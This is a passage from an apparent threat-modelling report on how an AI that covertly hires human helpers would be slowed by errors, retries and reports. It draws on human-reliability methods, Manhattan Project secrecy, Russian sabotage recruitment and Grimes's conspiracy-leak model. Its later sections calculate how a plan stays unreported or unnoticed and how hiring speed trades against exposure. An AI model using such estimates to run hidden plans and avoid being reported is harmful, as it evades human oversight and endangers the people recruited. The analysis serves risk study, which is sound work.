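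## Mistakes, and why secrecy makes more of them

A helper who never refuses, reports or quits can still delay a plan by doing the work badly. An error is a good-faith attempt that fails. *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses a similar definition, which covers any action outside acceptable limits and any failure to act when necessary, but excludes malevolent behaviour (Boring and Gertman, 2016). A mover who drops a crate on purpose has therefore defected, not made an error. The people who declared only part of the income in the tax experiment by Köbis and colleagues made no error either, because they did what they meant to do.

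### Kinds of error

In a slip, the helper knows what to do but does something else, such as typing 51 instead of 15. A helper may also misunderstand the instructions and carefully do the wrong thing, or understand them but lack the skill to follow them. Someone who mistyped a number will probably get it right next time, but someone who misread the request will repeat the mistake until somebody explains it, and someone who can't weld will keep producing bad welds.

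It is often unclear whether the AI or the helper made the mistake. If an AI asks for a parcel to go to the side door of a building that has two, a courier who picks the wrong one has followed the instructions. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* (2021), a review of research on accidents, argues for studying whole systems rather than individual mistakes. That is sensible for preventing accidents, but for estimating delay it still helps to separate the AI's mistakes from the helper's. The AI's mistakes caused most of the trouble at the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm. A better AI would write clearer instructions, but that would not prevent the mistakes couriers make because they are tired.

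A mistake can waste more time when it is discovered late. Suppose a helper assembles a machine in ten steps of an hour each and fits a part backwards in the second. If they notice at once, they lose an hour at most. If they notice only when the finished machine fails its test, and every later step depended on that part, they have to repeat nine hours of work.

Safety engineers call an error active if it directly triggers an incident, and latent if it stays unnoticed until something else goes wrong. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), an earlier version of the NRC course, reproduces a count of the errors behind 37 incidents at nuclear plants. Latent errors outnumbered active ones by more than four to one. Bad procedures and poor maintenance were nearly always latent errors, while wrong actions by operators were mostly active. The ratio is probably lower in everyday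 work. Staff at a nuclear plant watch their instruments all day and correct many active errors before they cause an incident, so those errors are not counted.

### How often people get a step wrong

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant need to estimate how often its staff will make mistakes, and tables of such estimates have been published for decades. One of the oldest methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Sandia National Laboratories first used for defence work in 1961. Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* later adapted it to reactors. An analyst using THERP divides a job into small actions, such as opening a valve, and looks up the probability of error for each. A person who works through a long written procedure and ticks off every item has a 0.3% chance of leaving out any given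 item. The chance rises to 1% if the person does not tick off items, and to 5% if the person does not use the written procedure.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in Britain in 1985, is quicker to use. The analyst chooses the closest match from nine general descriptions of a task. A NASA review of such methods lists all nine descriptions, and six of them show the range.

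| Type of task in HEART | Chance of error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Completely unfamiliar, done fast with no real idea of the consequences | 55% | 35–97% |
| Complex, needing a lot of understanding and skill | 16% | 12–28% |
| Fairly simple, but rushed or done with little attention | 9% | 6–13% |
| Routine, quick and well practised | 2% | 0.7–4.5% |
| Following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3% | 0.08–0.7% |
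| Anything that fits none of the descriptions | 3% | 0.8–11% |

These figures assume perfect conditions. HEART also has a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely, each with a maximum multiplier. For unfamiliarity it is 17, and for shortage of time it is 11. The analyst judges how far each condition applies, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If *P*₀ is the basic chance of error, *E* a condition's maximum multiplier and *A* the degree to which it applies, the adjusted chance is *P*₀ multiplied by

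(*E* − 1) × *A* + 1

for every condition in turn. Someone who is following a procedure under moderate time pressure (*A* = 0.5) has a multiplier of 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6, which raises the chance of error from 0.3% to 1.8%.

The numbers look more exact than they are. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, who wrote the THERP handbook, had very few records of errors at nuclear plants. In passages that NASA quotes, they say they extrapolated some values from loosely related measurements and based others on their own judgement, which they called "a regrettable state of affairs". Their estimates may also be too high. A participant in NASA's workshop on these methods compared THERP with simulator results for four or five events in the Space Shuttle programme, and each time THERP predicted more errors than occurred in the simulator.

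HEART has had a more thorough check. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data on the error-producing conditions. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found new evidence for the multiplier and in others only because they found none against it. Williams was checking his own method, so this was hardly an independent test.

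Direct counts of errors exist for some trained workers. In NRC requalification exams held in simulators, reactor operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. They had practised for this kind of test and knew somebody was watching. A person hired online for an afternoon would normally have no such preparation, although the task might well be easier than running a reactor.

### Fifty steps in a row

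Small error rates matter more in long procedures, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. At 0.3% a step, the HEART figure for following a procedure with some checking, the chance of completing 50 independent steps without an error is 0.997^50, or 86%. At 3%, the figure for a task that fits none of HEART's other descriptions, the chance is 0.97^50, or 22%.

HEART's likely ranges for its error rates make these results much less certain. With the range around 0.3%, the chance of completing 50 steps without error is between 70% and 96%. With the range around 3%, which applies to an unusual kind of job, that chance is between 0.3% and 67%.

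Errors also tend to cluster, as resignations do, because a helper who misunderstands the first step may get the next nine wrong for the same reason. Because the errors are concentrated in fewer attempts, more attempts finish without any than these figures suggest.

People also catch many of their own mistakes. If the helper in the 3% example notices and corrects half of them on the spot, the chance of finishing with no uncorrected error rises from 22% to 47%. This only works for mistakes the helper can recognise, and someone who has never seen the finished product may not realise that a part is on backwards.

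The error rate also depends on the time of day. Bell and Williams estimate that errors are about 2.4 times as likely at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. An AI can send instructions at any hour, and helpers who try to keep up will do some of their work when they are least reliable.

### Working without knowing why

HEART's multiplier for work that has little meaning to the person doing it is only 1.4, and Bell and Williams admit that there is too little data to say how much this condition matters. A helper who doesn't know what the work is for is also likely to misjudge its risks and to have trouble telling whether it is going well, and HEART gives each of these conditions a maximum multiplier of 4. If a helper following a procedure finds it meaningless and the other two conditions half apply, the chance of error per step is 0.3% × 1.4 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 2.6%. That is close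 to the rate at which only about a fifth of 50-step jobs finish without an error. The estimate is probably too high, because HEART treats the three conditions as independent and they overlap.

Secrecy probably causes more errors because people use the purpose of a job to fill gaps in the instructions. A courier who knows that a box contains a cake will keep it level without being told. The baristas in Stockholm could warn their AI manager about the exploding eggs because they knew what the eggs were for. A helper who doesn't know the purpose can only follow the instructions as written, and can't spot one that makes no sense.

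Two well-known examples come from the American project to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium for it. Few people at Oak Ridge knew what the uranium was for. In Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history collection, an engineer recalls that the staff never said "uranium" and called it "tube alloy" instead. Their superiors encouraged them to learn what their own jobs required and discouraged them from learning anything else.

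Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb as a young physicist, described one result some thirty years later in his talk *Los Alamos From Below*. Workers at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much of the explosive kind of uranium their samples contained, despite repeated instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing, although the Army wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's knowledge in one place. There he saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. He asked whether it would explode, which nobody at the plant had considered.

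The Army had considered the danger but misjudged it. It had worked out that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, but it did not know that a far smaller amount could start a deadly nuclear reaction if the uranium was in water. When Feynman inspected the plant, he found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the others stacked against the other side of its wall.

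This was a latent error on a large scale. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and the workers were following their instructions. They used the storerooms every day without understanding the danger, while the scientists who understood it were at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and had not seen the storerooms. An AI directing people from a distance could easily end up in the scientists' position, where it might know the whole plan but not the physical conditions at the site.

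The colonel in charge at Oak Ridge at first wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. He gave way when Feynman replied that people could not obey such rules unless they understood them. The staff then began making their own calculations and redesigning the plant, which they could not have done with the rules alone. But the Army had also complained, after Segrè's question about explosions, that outside information had upset people. Explaining the danger made the staff safer but also gave them more to worry about, and a principal with something to hide might care mainly about the worry.

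Feynman's other example concerns speed. At Los Alamos, a group of young soldiers with engineering ability ran long calculations on IBM punch-card machines. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had completed three problems in nine months. Feynman took charge and got permission to explain that they were working on a weapon. The soldiers began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. Feynman attributed this ninefold increase in speed entirely to the explanation.

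His own account contains another reason for the improvement. The soldiers had started to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colours. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, attributes a major part of the increase to this change. Archer's figures are slightly different, with less than one problem a month before the explanation and 12 in the four months from April to July 1945, but the final rate is the same three a month. The group also had a new supervisor. The previous one, Stanley Frankel, had become so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising anybody.

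Running three problems at once can at most triple the output, so if Feynman's figures are right, something else must have tripled it again. Better machines alone can't account for the change, because the group had used them since November 1944 and, as Archer notes, completed nothing in March 1945, probably the month of the explanation. The parallel running doesn't seem to be a rival cause either, since the soldiers worked it out after they learned what they were doing. The explanation probably helped a great deal, though nobody can say how much of the ninefold increase it produced.

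All this depends heavily on the recollection of one participant, Feynman, a famous storyteller who said in the same talk that he had a very bad memory. Archer also relies partly on Feynman's reminiscences. The computing story is about output and contains no figures on mistakes.

It does, however, show what informed helpers can do about mistakes. Near the end of the war, the group had a few weeks to finish an urgent calculation. A wrong number on one card would spoil its neighbours in the next cycle, then their neighbours, and so on through the deck. The usual remedy was to repeat everything from the point of the error. Instead, the soldiers ran a separate deck of the ten cards around the mistake, and this deck went through the machines faster than the full deck of 50. They caught up with the main calculation and replaced the spoiled cards. They were still making errors, but they understood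 the calculation well enough to repair one without stopping, whereas helpers who knew only how to feed cards into a machine would have had to repeat the work from the error.

### Saboteurs hired by message

More recently, Russian intelligence services have used people who know little about their employer. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the services have paid people across Europe, many of them recruited online, to carry out vandalism, arson and other attacks. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, count these incidents. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 between February 2022 and February 2026, involving 172 known perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal connection with Russian intelligence, and money was by far the most common motive. Recruiters misled many of the youngest,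 who often did not know who the real client was.

A handler who deals with recruits only by message has many of the problems an AI would have. Neither can go to the site, show anyone how to do the job or look at the result. In September 2024, a network working for Russian military intelligence tried twice to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine. On the second attempt, two men who had travelled from Spain failed to set it alight. The network also sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage, so it relied on another helper, who might have made mistakes too, to find out what the others had done.

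The comparison is loose in some respects. ICCT's count includes people whom handlers met in prison, through friends or before the war, as well as those they found online. One group of Serbians had reportedly been trained in person. The recruits were also committing crimes, often in a country they did not know, and fear and haste probably led to mistakes that someone running an ordinary errand would not make. But a state can send a professional when the amateurs fail, which an AI may be unable to do.

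The first ICCT and GLOBSEC study covered 110 incidents up to July 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. The perpetrators carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled the other 21, or 19%. An attack can be carried out and still achieve little. In November 2025, three men blew up a railway line in eastern Poland to derail trains, then escaped to Belarus. A train narrowly avoided the damaged section, so the attack did not have the result their handlers presumably wanted.

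The 19% is almost certainly too low as an estimate of how many plots the authorities stop. DW notes that intelligence services do not always disclose the plots they disrupt. If they had stopped another 40 without disclosing them, the true share would be 61 out of 150, or 41%. Failures that nobody noticed are also missing, such as a recruit who took the money and stayed at home, or one whose fire went out before anyone saw it. These are some of the most interesting cases for a study of human error, and their absence makes recruits look more competent than they are.

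Other gaps in the data make the recruits look less competent than they are. Many incidents become public only after an investigation ends or new evidence points to Russia. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its 2026 update, 29 took place before the update's monitoring period, the second half of 2025. A successful arson that investigators blamed on faulty wiring would never enter the data.

Arrests are the hardest outcome to interpret, because investigators often link an incident to Russia by catching a suspect. Cases with arrests are therefore far more likely to reach a dataset than cases in which everyone got away. In Serbia, for example, police arrested 11 people from the group that had received training, though the person who reportedly trained them is still at large. German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025 alone and rarely identified the perpetrators, while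 ICCT attributes just 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. If even a tenth of those 320 acts were the work of hired recruits, the recruits investigators know about are probably clumsier or unluckier than most.

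## What retries and workarounds cost in time

When a helper refuses a step, quits or makes a mistake, the principal usually tries again. Each retry takes time and gives somebody another chance to report the request. A small model shows how the delay and the risk of being reported build up over a long plan. *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design* (Smith and Eppinger, 1997) describes engineering projects similarly, as a series of tasks that each take a fixed time and have some chance of needing to be repeated.

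### The model

Suppose helpers carry out the steps of a plan one after another. An attempt at a step succeeds with probability *s*. It fails harmlessly with probability *f*, when the helper refuses, quits or makes a mistake that somebody notices at once. It leads to a report with probability *r*. These are the only possible outcomes, so *s* + *f* + *r* = 1.

After a harmless failure the principal tries again with the same chances, while a success or a report ends the step. Let *A* be the average number of attempts at a step. There is always a first attempt, and with probability *f* it leaves the principal where it started, with another *A* attempts to expect. Therefore

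*A* = 1 + *fA*, which gives *A* = 1/(1 − *f*) = 1/(*s* + *r*).

Let *P* be the chance that the step succeeds before anyone reports it. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails harmlessly and the principal again has a chance *P*. Therefore

*P* = *s* + *fP*, which gives *P* = *s*/(1 − *f*) = *s*/(*s* + *r*).

The number of harmless failures does not affect whether a step ends in success or in a report, so steps that succeed also take 1/(*s* + *r*) attempts on average. The times below are averages for plans that reach the end.

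### Twenty steps at two days an attempt

As an illustration, suppose a plan has 20 steps in sequence and each attempt at a step takes two days. An attempt has a 0.70 chance of success (*s*), a 0.28 chance of failure followed by a retry (*f*), and a 0.02 chance of a report (*r*). Ideal helpers would finish in 40 days. These helpers need an average of 1/0.72 = 1.39 attempts per step, so the plan takes 20 × 2 × 1.39, or about 56 days, which is 16 days longer. The chance of completing a step without a report is 0.70/0.72, or 97.2%, and the chance of completing all 20 is (0.70/0.72)^20, or 57%.

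Some plans would be luckier than others. About 70% of those that finish would take between 50 and 62 days.

If the helpers are less willing or less competent, with *s* = 0.50, *f* = 0.48 and *r* = 0.02, each step needs 1/0.52 = 1.92 attempts on average. The plan then takes about 77 days, and the chance of finishing unreported is (0.50/0.52)^20, or 46%.

| *s* | *f* | *r* | Average time to finish | Chance of finishing unreported |
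|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 40 days | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 56 days | 57% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 77 days | 46% |
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 56 days | 75% |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 53 days | 25% |

Harmless failures stretch the schedule, while rare reports decide whether the plan survives. When reports rise from one attempt in a hundred to five, the chance of finishing unreported falls from 75% to 25%, and the time hardly changes. (It falls slightly because the extra reports replace harmless failures.)

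Harmless failures also lower the plan's chance of success, because each retry could lead someone to report it. Even with no failures, 20 attempts carry a 33% risk of a report. The retries in the 77-day example add 21 percentage points to that risk.

A report often doesn't end the plan, although the figures above are calculated as if it always did. If half of all reports have no effect beyond making the principal lose an attempt, the 56-day plan has a 75% chance of finishing (fourth row).

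### How realistic are the inputs?

Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) offers a rough check on the times and success rates. It compares freelancers hired through Upwork with a service Toloka sells that combines AI and human experts. On 94 desk tasks such as market research and data entry, the freelancers took an average of 52.7 hours from job posting to result, with a median of 35. Raters judged 53% of their results good, 26% mediocre and 21% bad. That puts *s* at about 0.53 if only good work counts, or 0.79 if the mediocre results are usable. Toloka had a commercial interest in the comparison. It also chose the cheapest acceptable bidders, so better-paid freelancers might do better.

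The two-day figure is probably too high for refusals. The median freelancer in Toloka's test started work 4.6 hours after the job was posted, which suggests that replacing someone who refuses at the outset could take hours. If every failed attempt took half a day and every successful one two days, the 56-day plan would take 44 days and the 77-day plan 49. Two days is more realistic when someone quits halfway or hands in bad work.

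We set the reporting rate at 2%, below the 5% of MITRE employees who reported a real recruiter's email, because we assume many helpers would see nothing odd.

*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), a small project in Egypt, provides a better test of physical work. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol directed two paid workers in Cairo by chat. It had five afternoon shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as possible, and it made two. A worker could assemble a lamp in five to ten minutes once a light and a stand were in the same place, but getting them there was harder. Of the workers' 19 first requests for an item, 12 failed because the shop was out of stock, sold only a different kind or could not supply enough. The workers also made mistakes, such as misreading an instruction or changing route without saying so. They averaged roughly 0.45 and 0.76 mistakes an hour, or about 23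 in total over 19 hours each.

The workers had agreed to build lamps and knew that an AI was in charge, so the project provides no evidence about *r*. It does show several ways real retries are messier than the model's.

### Errors found late

The model covers only errors that somebody notices at once. If a helper makes a mistake in step 6 that every later step builds on, and nobody notices until after step 20, the helpers have to repeat 15 steps. With the inputs of the 56-day example, this adds about 42 days, for a total of 97. The repeated steps can also lead to reports, so the chance of finishing unreported drops from 57% to 37%. If a test after step 10 had revealed the mistake, the repeat would have taken 14 days and the chance would have been 49%.

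Kenneth Cooper, a consultant who analysed more than 60 large development projects, argued that such repeats are a major reason projects run late. In *The rework cycle* (1993), he reports that redoing work could make up most of the effort on a complex project and usually took several rounds, often long after the first attempt. In *Project Dynamics*, a 2012 lecture at MIT, Lyneis calls undiscovered rework one of the most important single causes of overruns and adds that most reporting systems overestimate real progress. Lyneis was teaching a version of the approach that Cooper helped to develop, so the lecture is not independent support.

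Software projects provide evidence against a large effect. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) found no sign in 171 projects that problems became harder to fix when developers left them for longer, although many practitioners and researchers believe that some do. Software may be unusually easy to correct, because developers can reach a faulty line of code without taking anything physical apart. A mistake in a physical plan can also be easy to isolate. If nothing depended on step 6, repeating it would take about three days no matter when someone discovered the mistake. The 42 days are therefore close to the worst case for a single mistake at step 6.

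Some errors surface late because people hide them. *The Liar's Club* (2003) uses a simulation of product development to argue that hiding known rework from managers and colleagues makes delays disproportionately worse. A freelancer paid on completion has a reason to say that a job went fine even if it didn't.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 job listings from May 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman, and found that 37% asked for a photo and 58% for written confirmation. A photo can reveal a wrong part within minutes, whereas a written confirmation may only repeat the helper's misunderstanding. But in Cairo, about 9 of the 53 photos that Ahmed and Khalil counted needed a second picture or a follow-up question.

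The simple formula for how long a plan takes no longer works when some mistakes can send the plan back further than others. *An analytical approach to estimate the expected duration and variance* (2016) notes that most research on projects with repeated tasks relies on simulation for this reason.

### A pause after each suspicious question

A helper may ask what a job is for and take time to think about the answer. If this happens in 30% of attempts and takes a day each time, it adds 0.3 days to the average attempt and lengthens the 56-day plan to 64 days. The chance of finishing without being reported stays at 57% if the helpers then behave as they would have without the pause.

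That is optimistic for the principal, because people can use the day to look up the client or ask a friend. If the pause raised *r* from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowered *f* by the same amount, the plan would take 63 days and its chance of finishing unreported would fall to 43%. But some questions clear up misunderstandings. An innocent question about which door to use might prevent a two-day retry.

### Workarounds that need new people

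The model also lets the principal repeat a step until it works, but some steps never will. Suppose one of the 20 steps is impossible, and the principal tries it three times before replacing it with three new steps for new helpers. The 56-day plan then takes about 67 days, and its chance of finishing unreported falls to 51%. These figures don't include time to redesign the plan or find people with different skills. New helpers also know less about the work, and in Lyneis's project models inexperienced staff make more mistakes. Lowering *s* for the new steps would make both results worse.

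One workaround in the lamp project was probably unnecessary. Sol bought one of a shop's five folding phone stands, which could hold a light. Later, when it was short of stands, it designed another out of card with a worker, which took four rounds of photos. This stand held the second and last lamp. Sol never bought the shop's other four stands, although they cost only about 180 pounds each. Going back to the shop would have been an ordinary retry and could have supplied stands for several more lamps.

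An AI may also give up on a step that could still succeed, a possibility the model excludes. Ahmed and Khalil built a simulation of the first two shifts and ran it with Sol and with Claude Opus 5.5. In 11 of its 15 runs without advance advice, Opus stopped looking for lights or stands while more were still for sale. Giving up early reduces the time spent on retries but leaves the job unfinished, so measuring delay only in successful plans would miss these failures.

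### Steps that few people can do

If only three people within reach can do a step, the principal may run out of helpers before anyone reports it. With *s* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.28, the chance that all three attempts fail harmlessly is 0.28^3, or about 2%. With *s* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.48, it is 11%. Without a workaround, harmless failures alone can then end a plan. If four of the 20 steps in the 77-day plan had this 11% risk, the plan's chance of finishing unreported would fall from 46% to 29%.

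When few people can do a job, those people also tend to be busy. If each of the three has a five-day waiting list and backs out only after starting the job, a failed attempt takes about a week instead of two days.

In Cairo the workers were not allowed to do any wiring, so Sol depended on technicians. The technicians missed three of the five times they had promised. A missed time does not always delay the rest of the plan. In the best simulated runs, Sol had ordered the wiring days before it needed the parts. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that delays of 30 to 60 minutes would have reduced the number of lamps in those runs by an average of only 0.04 per run, while delays of about two hours on the day of collection would have reduced it by between 1.2 and 2.3. In the model, every step starts as soon as the previous one ends, so it overstates the delay in a plan with spare time between steps.

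### What faster thinking saves

An AI can think much faster than a person, but this shortens only the principal's share of the work. If a human principal took half a day after every attempt to decide what to do next, the 56-day plan, which has about 28 attempts, would take 69 days. An AI that decided instantly would save those 13 or 14 days, but the helpers would still need the other 56 to travel, work and sleep.

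The average wait for a reply can be calculated the same way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is available to AI agents with probability *a* in each period, so the average wait is 1/*a* periods. If a courier has a one-in-four chance of checking messages in any hour, the average wait is four hours, no matter how quickly the AI writes.

Speeding up one step can also leave more work for the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. By the tenth month output had nearly doubled, but so had the number of code changes each reviewer had to handle. Automated tools took over much of the reviewing, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. A principal can't hand a step to software this way if the step requires a person to do physical work.

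AI systems also cause some of the delay themselves. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated workplace, agents failed 573 checks because they waited past deadlines they knew about. They failed another 108 because they worked out an answer or prepared a file but never sent it. In Cairo, Sol waited a day after its first lamp worked before sending out the parts for more lamps.

Better thinking could save more time than faster thinking if it led the AI to choose better helpers and give clearer instructions. Raising *s* from 0.50 to 0.70 takes 21 days off the 77-day plan. In the Cairo simulation, a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them raised Sol's average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2. There is no evidence yet that these scores predict results with real workers, and Ahmed and Khalil wrote the advice with Sol's earlier mistakes in mind. But the size of the gain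 suggests that Sol mostly lacked local knowledge. In the real project, Sol tried to get this knowledge remotely through about 60 calls and emails. None produced a usable quote, partly because its phone and email tools worked badly. Every fact it could act on came from the workers' own calls and visits to shops.

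## Moving fast against staying unnoticed

The 56-day plan in the last section used one helper at a time. A principal in a hurry could hire several people for the same step and use whichever result came first. Refusals and mistakes would then cause less delay, but more people would see each request, and any of them might report it.

Whether haste makes a plan easier to notice depends on where the exposure comes from. Part of it comes from each person the principal contacts, who may find the request odd. Another part builds up day by day even if the principal contacts nobody new, because a landlord may look into a rented garage or a bank may review an account. Suppose each request has a chance *r* of leading to a report, and each day brings a further chance *h* of discovery. If these chances are independent, a plan that takes *n* requests and *T* days stays unnoticed with probability

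(1 − *r*)^*n* × (1 − *h*)^*T*.

Adding helpers increases *n* and usually reduces *T*. Hiring more people to finish sooner always raises exposure if only requests carry a risk (*h* = 0), and always lowers it if only days do (*r* = 0). Most plans face both risks, so the effect depends on how many extra requests the principal makes for each day it saves.

### Three helpers for every step

In the 56-day plan, each attempt takes two days and has a 0.70 chance of success, a 0.28 chance of a harmless failure and a 0.02 chance of a report. Suppose the principal hires three helpers at once for each of the 20 steps, the helpers act independently, and any report ends the plan.

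The chance that none of the three reports is 0.98^3, or 0.941, so the chance of at least one report is 0.059. The chance that all three fail harmlessly and the principal has to try again is 0.28^3, or 0.022. Subtracting this from 0.941 gives a 0.919 chance that at least one succeeds and nobody reports.

A step now takes 1/(1 − 0.022) = 1.022 rounds on average, so the plan takes 20 × 2 × 1.022, or about 41 days. The chance that a step succeeds before anyone reports it is 0.919/(0.919 + 0.059), or 94.0%, and the chance of completing all 20 is 0.940^20, or 29%. Hiring three people at a time saves about 15 days and cuts the chance of finishing unreported from 57% to 29%.

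| Helpers hired at once for each step | Average requests | Average time to finish | Chance of finishing unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 56 days | 57% |
| 2 | 43 | 43 days | 42% |
| 3 | 61 | 41 days | 29% |
| 5 | 100 | 40 days | 13% |

Adding a second helper accounts for most of the time saved. Each step still takes two days, so the plan takes at least 40 days however many helpers there are. Helpers after the second therefore add risk and save almost no time.

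These figures leave out the risk that each day adds. Including it helps the faster plan, but if the daily risk is modest, the slower plan is still safer.

| Chance of discovery each day | One helper per step | Three helpers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 29% |
| 1% | 33% | 19% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

The two plans are equally likely to finish unnoticed when the daily risk is just under 5%, but at that level both have almost no chance of doing so. The faster plan saves 15 days but takes about 34 more requests, so it is less likely to be noticed only if a day is somewhat more than twice as risky as a request. This can also be true when both plans have a good chance of finishing unnoticed. If only one request in a thousand led to a report, the faster plan would be less likely to be noticed at any daily risk above about 0.2%. An analyst therefore can't assume that a faster plan is always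 easier to notice.

The calculation probably overstates both the time saved and the added risk, because people who read the same request seldom react independently. But hiring several people for one job can itself look suspicious. Three couriers who each saw nothing odd in the errand might suspect something if they met at the same door.

A principal can also save time without adding people if its existing helpers work faster. This reduces the daily risk without changing the number of requests, at least until hurried helpers make more mistakes and the retries add requests.

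### How long a group can keep a secret

Values for *h* are hard to find, because people who keep a secret successfully leave no record of how risky each day was. The best-known attempt to estimate the risk is David Robert Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago, because so many people would have had to keep quiet.

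Suppose *N* people share a secret and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in any year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them leaks it in a given year is

*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Grimes treats *φ* as a steady rate, which makes the chance that the secret is out after *t* years

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*).

He assumes that a single leak exposes everything, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

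When *p* × *N* is small, *φ* is close to *pN*, and the risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. Twenty people who keep a secret for one year are then about as risky as two who keep it for ten. A principal could therefore double its workforce without raising the risk of exposure if doing so halved the time. The three-helper plan does not meet this condition, because three people working for 41 days make 123 person-days, more than twice the 56 in the original plan. Helpers also still know what they did after they finish, so the risk keeps growing until the plan can no longer be stopped.

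To estimate *p*, Grimes used three scandals that insiders had brought to light. He assumed that by the time each came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting *L* to one half and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − (1 − ln 2/*t*)^(1/*N*).

| Exposed case | People | Years | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
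| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, which is the most generous to conspirators. At that rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5% can have about 2,500 members for five years, 1,257 for ten years or 125 for a century. The FBI rate would lower the five-year limit to about 42, so the limit depends heavily on which scandal the rate comes from.

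The formula also treats the yearly probability *φ* as a rate, so it understates the risk when *φ* is large, as it can be even for a small group if its members are likely to talk. If 20 helpers each have a 5% chance of talking within a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%, as in the section on reporting, but Grimes's formula gives 47%. Since *φ* cannot exceed 1, the formula implies that even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

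A different mistake led to a published correction. The original paper also covered groups that shrink as their members die, and put the current group size into the formula. For 5,000 conspirators with an average age of 40, this gave a chance of exposure that rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. The chance that a secret has come out by a given date can never fall, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Readers objected to the equations within days. One complained in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that removing the flawed parts would leave only a standard probability curve.

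In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced *tφ* with the integral of *φ* over time, which adds up each year's risk based on how many conspirators were alive. The results for groups of constant size, including all the limits given above, did not change. For a one-off event whose participants die off, Grimes had originally written that the risk passes 5% at around 650 people. The corrected figure is 1,328 people within ten years. He uses the corrected formula in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

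The correction did not address the weakest part of the argument, the data. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the data omit secrets that were never exposed, which nobody can count. If, for every surveillance programme like the NSA's that came out within six years, nine others of the same size stayed secret, the chance of exposure by that time would be 10%, not 50%, and the leak rate would fall to about a seventh of Grimes's figure. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may have made *p* too high, but thinks his other assumptions were generous enough to outweigh this.

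The headcounts are generous. The NSA figure of 30,000 is the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the leak rate per person was a hundred times higher than Grimes's estimate. The two errors work in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. In the Tuskegee case, the researchers had published their work in medical journals all along. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, adds that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A 56-day plan that comes to light after a year has stayed secret long enough.

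Grimes's leak rate is far too low to apply to people an AI might hire online. Even the 5% reporting rate for the real recruiter's email at MITRE is more than ten thousand times his yearly figure. Most of the people in his headcounts had nothing to report, and many of those who did would have risked their careers by reporting it. A hired stranger who finds a request odd has much less to lose.

### How secret groups use their time

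In Grimes's model, everyone in a group knows the whole secret. Sociologists who study covert networks (groups that hide their members or activities) look at who is in contact with whom. They mostly describe a group by its density (the share of possible pairs who are in contact) and its centralisation (how far contacts run through a few people).

Bonnie Erickson's 1981 study of secret societies, one of the earliest in this field, compares several historical cases, including the prisoners' underground at Auschwitz and a circle of marijuana users in Cheltenham, England. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of the research, summarises the study as showing that the way each group recruited shaped its structure. A few people controlled who could join the Auschwitz network, and it became centralised. In Cheltenham nobody controlled recruitment, and the network had no clear centre.

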